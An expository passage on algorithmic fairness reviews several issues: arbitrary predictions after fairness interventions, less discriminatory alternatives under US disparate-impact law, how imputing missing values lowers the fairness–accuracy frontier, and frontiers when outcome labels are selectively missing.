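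One experiment used 50,000 records from ENEM, the Brazilian college entrance exam, to predict whether a student would score high or low in humanities. The interventions reduced the average violation of equalized odds from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. A plot of fairness against accuracy would show this improvement, but not how consistent the models' scores are. Under Reduction and a method that changes predictions the model is unsure about, the scores became much less consistent for half of the students, though more consistent for the other half. In another student-performance task, the original models had mostly agreed, but after an intervention about 20% of students got predictions comparable to a coin flip.

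A fairness constraint can lead to more disagreement between classifiers, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues give an example with one feature and a single threshold for everyone. Without a fairness constraint, the best threshold is 0, and its fairness violation is 0.15. If the constraint allows at most 0.10, that threshold is ruled out, and two others, one on each side of it, are equally accurate and equally fair. For people whose feature value falls between these two thresholds, the decision depends on which one the developer happens to choose.

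Even a classifier with no epistemic discrimination can make arbitrary decisions. The lender's best classifier under exact equalized odds lies on the frontier, but it denies some applicants a loan because of a random draw.

Interventions don't always cause arbitrariness. In the ENEM experiment, the LevEqOpp models agreed with each other on 90% of students. Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several models, and prove that the chance of two averages differing by more than a given amount falls exponentially as the number of models in each grows. With 30 models per average on ENEM, the scores of the least consistent students became about as stable as before the intervention. The averaged models remained fair in the experiments, but there is no proof that they always will. Averaging also requires training the model many times, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

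Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) provide independent evidence in *When mitigating bias is unfair*. They applied several interventions to five datasets, tuned them to similar accuracy and fairness, and recorded whose predictions each one changed. Fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. This measure is harsh, because adding another method to the comparison can lower it but never raise it. Their repeated runs of a single method are more informative. On Adult, one version of Reduction changed about 19% of predictions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. The same method was fairly stable on COMPAS, where the corresponding figures were 31% and 30%.

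### What a gap means in US law

The gap to the frontier resembles the idea of a less discriminatory alternative in US law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three steps in an employment case. The plaintiff shows that the practice affects groups differently. The employer then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. To win after that, the plaintiff must show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that meets the same need with less disparity and without undue hardship.

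If a model has some disparity and lies below the true frontier, an equally accurate model with less disparity exists. Cen and colleagues therefore propose using a model's distance from the frontier as evidence that such an alternative exists. They suggest that plaintiffs, who usually can't afford to train a model as large as the employer's, train as few as seven small models, fit a formula for the frontier to them, and extrapolate to the larger size. They have tested the formula only on simulated data, using cross-entropy (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) instead of accuracy.

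Algorithm 1 would be less useful to a plaintiff, because a gap between a model and the algorithm's bound may only mean that the bound is too loose. A model close to the bound has little room for improvement, which would help the employer. Even then, a model near the frontier for one fairness measure may be far from the frontier for another. Wang and colleagues' benchmark measures violations of equalized odds, while courts typically compare the rates at which groups are selected, which corresponds to statistical parity.

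Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists, because there are many ways to distribute the same number of errors. They want the law to require companies to search for one before using a model with disparate effects. They cite the lender Upstart, where an independent monitor found models with less disparity and comparable performance after a fairly limited search. Their argument can hold even if existing interventions are already near the frontier, because they start from models built for performance alone and count two models as equal if their performance differs by less than some small margin. In the ENEM experiment, giving up one point of accuracy removed most of the violation of equalized odds.

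Proving that a particular model is a real alternative is harder. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that if no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on a company's old data and no disparity on new data. It selects exactly the people with positive labels in the old data and everyone in the new data. No company could use this rule, but it passes a test based only on measured accuracy and disparity. Data that neither side has used would normally expose it, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such data. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness that considers the proposed model's complexity. The same objection applies to any gap measured on a model's own training data.

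Searching for the best alternative is also computationally intractable in general. But Laufer and colleagues found that, in practice, generating many random variants of a model sometimes reduced disparity on new data with no loss in performance. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) also raises the concern that if the definition only requires an alternative to meet the company's needs, the alternative can leave consumers strictly worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group.

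## When one group's data has more missing values

Real records are often less complete for some groups than for others. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) reports that 35.5% of White and Asian students in the HSLS survey didn't give their second caregiver's level of education, compared with 51.0% of students from underrepresented minorities. In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues examine how such a difference affects the frontier.

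Adult and COMPAS have too few missing values for this experiment, so Wang and colleagues created more. They erased each feature value with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for people in group 0 (women in Adult, African-Americans in COMPAS) and 10% for people in group 1. Adult has five features besides sex, so at the highest rate only about 0.2% of women kept all five, compared with 59% of men. They then replaced each missing value with the most common remaining value of that feature (mode imputation) and ran Algorithm 1, Reduction and the baseline classifier on the filled-in data.

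As more of group 0's values went missing, both the computed frontier and Reduction's curve fell. Reduction could still make the groups' error rates similar, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that fairness interventions become much less effective when one group has more missing values. Because the frontier fell, at least part of the drop in Reduction's curve was unavoidable for any intervention applied to the same filled-in data.

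### Why both groups lose accuracy

In the earlier lender example, the payment record is right for 90% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, and the best accuracy under exact equalized odds is 60%. Suppose the lender loses half of group 0's records at random and marks those applicants as having a clean record. The surviving records are still right 60% of the time, but the filled-in ones are right only 50% of the time, because half of these applicants would repay. Group 0's accuracy is now at most 55%. Exact equalized odds requires the same accuracy in group 1, so the frontier drops from 60% to 55%, even though group 1's records are intact.

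| Share of group 0's records lost | Best accuracy without a fairness constraint | Best accuracy under exact equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 60% |
| 10% | 74.5% | 59% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 55% |
| 70% | 71.5% | 53% |

Without a constraint, only group 0 loses accuracy, and since it is half of the applicants, the overall loss is half as large. Wang and colleagues explain their own result by saying that group 0 becomes harder to predict and the constraint makes the model perform similarly for both groups. Group 1's loss does not make decisions more accurate for anyone in group 0.

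### Filling in gaps is a modeling choice

Wang and colleagues treat the whole fall in the frontier as aleatoric discrimination. But they computed the frontier after filling in missing values, and the developer chooses how to do that. If mode imputation reduces accuracy, their method counts the loss as a limit of the data, although under their definitions a loss from the developer's choices is epistemic. This objection is an inference from the design of the experiment, and they don't discuss it.

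The lender example shows how such a loss can arise. Half of group 0's records are missing, and the tolerance is now 0.35. If the lender knows which records are missing, it can toss a coin for those applicants and follow the record for everyone else. It then approves 55% of group 0's repayers and 45% of its defaulters, compared with 90% and 10% in group 1. Both differences are exactly 35 points, and accuracy is 72.5%, the same as without a constraint.

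A lender that has marked every missing record as clean can't do this, because it can't tell these applicants from those whose records really are clean. If it approves everyone marked clean, it approves 70% of group 0's defaulters, 60 points more than in group 1. To stay within the tolerance, it has to reject some applicants whose records really are clean. Its best possible accuracy is then about 71%, roughly 1.5 points lower than if it hadn't filled in the gaps. Under exact equalized odds, both lenders can reach the same accuracy, 55%.

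Imputation can never raise the frontier, because anyone who has the data with gaps could fill them in. One could therefore measure how much it lowers the frontier by running Algorithm 1 twice, once on the filled-in data and once with "missing" as a separate value of each feature. This would have been easy, since Wang and colleagues had already divided many features into bands. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) note in *Imputation for prediction* that a separate category is often the most effective treatment for such features.

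In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) also attribute disparities from imputation to the developer's choices. They call disparities that result from wrong technical choices "technical bias", and their main example is filling in values under false assumptions about why they are missing. They compared 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets with six types of model, in 29,736 runs. No method was best for every kind of missingness, and the choice involved trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and the stability of predictions. They didn't apply fairness interventions, so their results don't show how much of the fall in Wang and colleagues' frontier came from mode imputation.

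### What imputation discards

Feng, Calmon and Wang, two of whom also worked on the frontier paper, proved that the cost of imputation can be large. A person's missing pattern is the record of which of their features are missing, and it can be informative. In surveys about drinking, for example, missing answers often go with alcoholism because of the stigma. Their Theorem 1 considers a single feature with separate values, such as yes or no, under equalized odds with any tolerance. For every number a below 1/3, there is a data distribution with two properties:

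- The missing pattern carries −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits of information about the label.
- Whatever values one fills in, the best achievable accuracy is at least a lower than it was with the gaps left in.

Suppose a = 0.1, and 10% of people have the positive label, with the feature missing for all of them. The other 90% have the negative label, and their feature is 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half. Knowing whether the feature is missing provides about 0.47 bits of information about the label, which is all there is. A classifier that predicts the positive label exactly when the feature is missing is always right, in every group.

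If someone fills in the missing values with 1, 55% of people have a 1, and most of them have the negative label. The best classifier then predicts the negative label for everyone and is right 90% of the time. Filling in 0 gives the same result. More data or a better model can't recover the lost 10 percentage points of accuracy.

The theorem proves that such distributions exist, not that every dataset with informative gaps loses this much accuracy. The fairness constraint doesn't cause the loss in the example, since the best accuracy on the filled-in data is 90% with or without it. The loss also depends on the filled-in values looking like real ones. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite earlier theory showing that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough model can predict optimally even when the average replaces every missing value. For a finely measured quantity, almost nobody has exactly the average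 value, so the model can treat it as a code for "missing". Mode imputation on banded features, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiment, doesn't leave such a code.

Feng and colleagues propose keeping the information about which values are missing. Their simplest method replaces missing values with zero and adds an indicator for each feature, which is 1 if the feature is missing and 0 otherwise. One can then apply any existing fairness intervention. In a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, the indicator shifts a person's score by a fixed amount when the feature is missing. This amounts to learning the best value to fill in. Of two more flexible methods, one also lets the weights of the other features change depending on which values are missing, and the other groups people by which values they are missing and trains a separate fair classifier for each group.

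They tested these methods on people the models hadn't seen, using several versions of COMPAS and Adult with different patterns of missing values. In one version of COMPAS, they erased the number of prior convictions for a random 20% of defendants. In another, they erased it for 10% of those who didn't reoffend and 40% of those who did, so that a missing value was evidence of reoffending. The new methods did about as well as ordinary imputation when values were missing at random. When missingness was informative, adding indicators gave clearly better results, especially in accuracy.

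HSLS is a more realistic test because its missing values occur naturally. Feng and colleagues tried missing indicators with six fairness interventions on a subset of 11 features. The indicators improved the trade-off between fairness and accuracy for five interventions, one of them only marginally, but not for EqOdds. The researchers plot the improvements but don't state their sizes.

Indicators also have limits when missing values carry information. In a synthetic dataset of 2,400 points, one of two features was missing for 800 points, and for those points the other feature predicted the opposite of what it predicted for the rest. An indicator can shift a linear classifier's score but can't reverse the effect of another feature, so a linear classifier with an indicator did much worse than separate classifiers for each missing pattern, which were nearly perfect. Using the missing pattern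 also gives people an incentive to leave a question blank if the model treats a blank more favorably than their true answer.

### When the gaps are random

If values are missing completely at random, the pattern of gaps carries no information about the label, and the kind of loss in Theorem 1 can't arise. An indicator then can't replace the information that was in the missing values, so the lender's limit under exact equalized odds stays at 55%. The gaps in Wang and colleagues' experiment were random within each group, so much of the fall in their frontier would probably have remained even with indicators.

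Indicators may still help a little, since knowing which records were missing helped the lender at a tolerance of 0.35. Le Morvan and Varoquaux erased 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets at random and found that indicators generally improved predictions. They suggest that the best prediction often jumps at filled-in values, and that an indicator makes this jump easier to learn. More accurate imputation helped much less. With their strongest model, raising the imputation score by 0.3, about the gap between the best and worst methods, raised the prediction score by less than 0.01, where 1 is perfect on both scores. They studied numerical predictions and didn't measure fairness, but their results suggest that a more sophisticated method than mode imputation would not have restored much accuracy.

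Arif Khan and colleagues criticize studies that erase values at random from Adult and COMPAS, because in realistic data, values are missing more often in disadvantaged groups and in features closely related to group membership. Wang and colleagues erase more values in the disadvantaged group, but at the same rate for every feature. Arif Khan and colleagues also had to simulate missing values, because they knew of no dataset with naturally missing values that documents the mechanisms they wanted to compare. There is therefore still little evidence from naturally missing data.

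It is also unclear whether filling in missing values (imputation) equally well for each group would make the final decisions fairer. Tadayontahmasebi, Jeong and Pedarsani (2025) prove that doing so affects whether a model trained only on complete records is equally accurate across groups, and they propose a method that aims to impute values equally well. In experiments by Arif Khan and colleagues, making imputation fairer did not make the model fairer.

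### Deciding which data to collect

Wang and colleagues recommend using the frontier to guide data collection and cleaning. Suppose the lender, with half of group 0's records missing, can afford either to recover those records or to buy data that would make its predictions for group 1 perfect. Without a fairness constraint, recovering the records raises the best possible accuracy by 2.5 points, and buying the data raises it by 5. Under exact equalized odds, recovering the records raises it by 5 points, and buying the data doesn't raise it at all, because group 0 still limits the accuracy for both groups. A lender that must satisfy equalized odds would therefore choose the wrong project if it looked only at unconstrained accuracy.

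The frontier after a project depends on data the lender doesn't have yet, so the lender would need a pilot sample with the new information to estimate how the frontier would move. Wang and colleagues suggest the same analysis for misreported answers and measurement errors but haven't carried it out. It would require correct values for at least some people.

### Missing outcomes

The label can be missing too. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them loans, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. This is called the selective labels problem. Earlier sections considered wrongly recorded labels, but here some people, often those the existing system rejected, have no label. FairFront can't be computed directly because the joint distribution of features, groups and labels is unknown.

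Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what one can still learn about a frontier. They judge a decision rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups' approval rates. A rule is on their frontier if no other rule is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. They compare only rules that don't use group membership as an input.

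Their first method makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It tests an existing rule by counting the rule as right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. Suppose a lender's current rule rejects all applicants of a certain type. Of the 100 such applicants in its files, 70 got loans under an earlier policy, and 56 of those repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, rejecting everyone is right for only 44 applicants, while approving everyone is right for 56. Approval is therefore more accurate, whatever the missing outcomes are.

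Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to both groups and to the difference in approval rates. If the existing rule fails the test, they can construct a single alternative that lowers both groups' error rates without increasing the difference in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could help a plaintiff who must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. If the rule passes, it may be on the frontier, but the data can't confirm it. The method also requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant, so it can't be used where the lender has always rejected a certain type.

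Their second method identifies the frontier exactly, but needs stronger assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is observed must not depend on what it would have been, and everyone must have some chance of having their outcome observed. The method can then give more weight to people whose outcomes were observed but were unlikely to be, so that they also represent similar people whose outcomes are missing. The first assumption fails if, for example, a judge releases defendants partly because of something not in the file. The October 2026 draft develops the theory and the statistical tests, but does not yet include the applications to real data.
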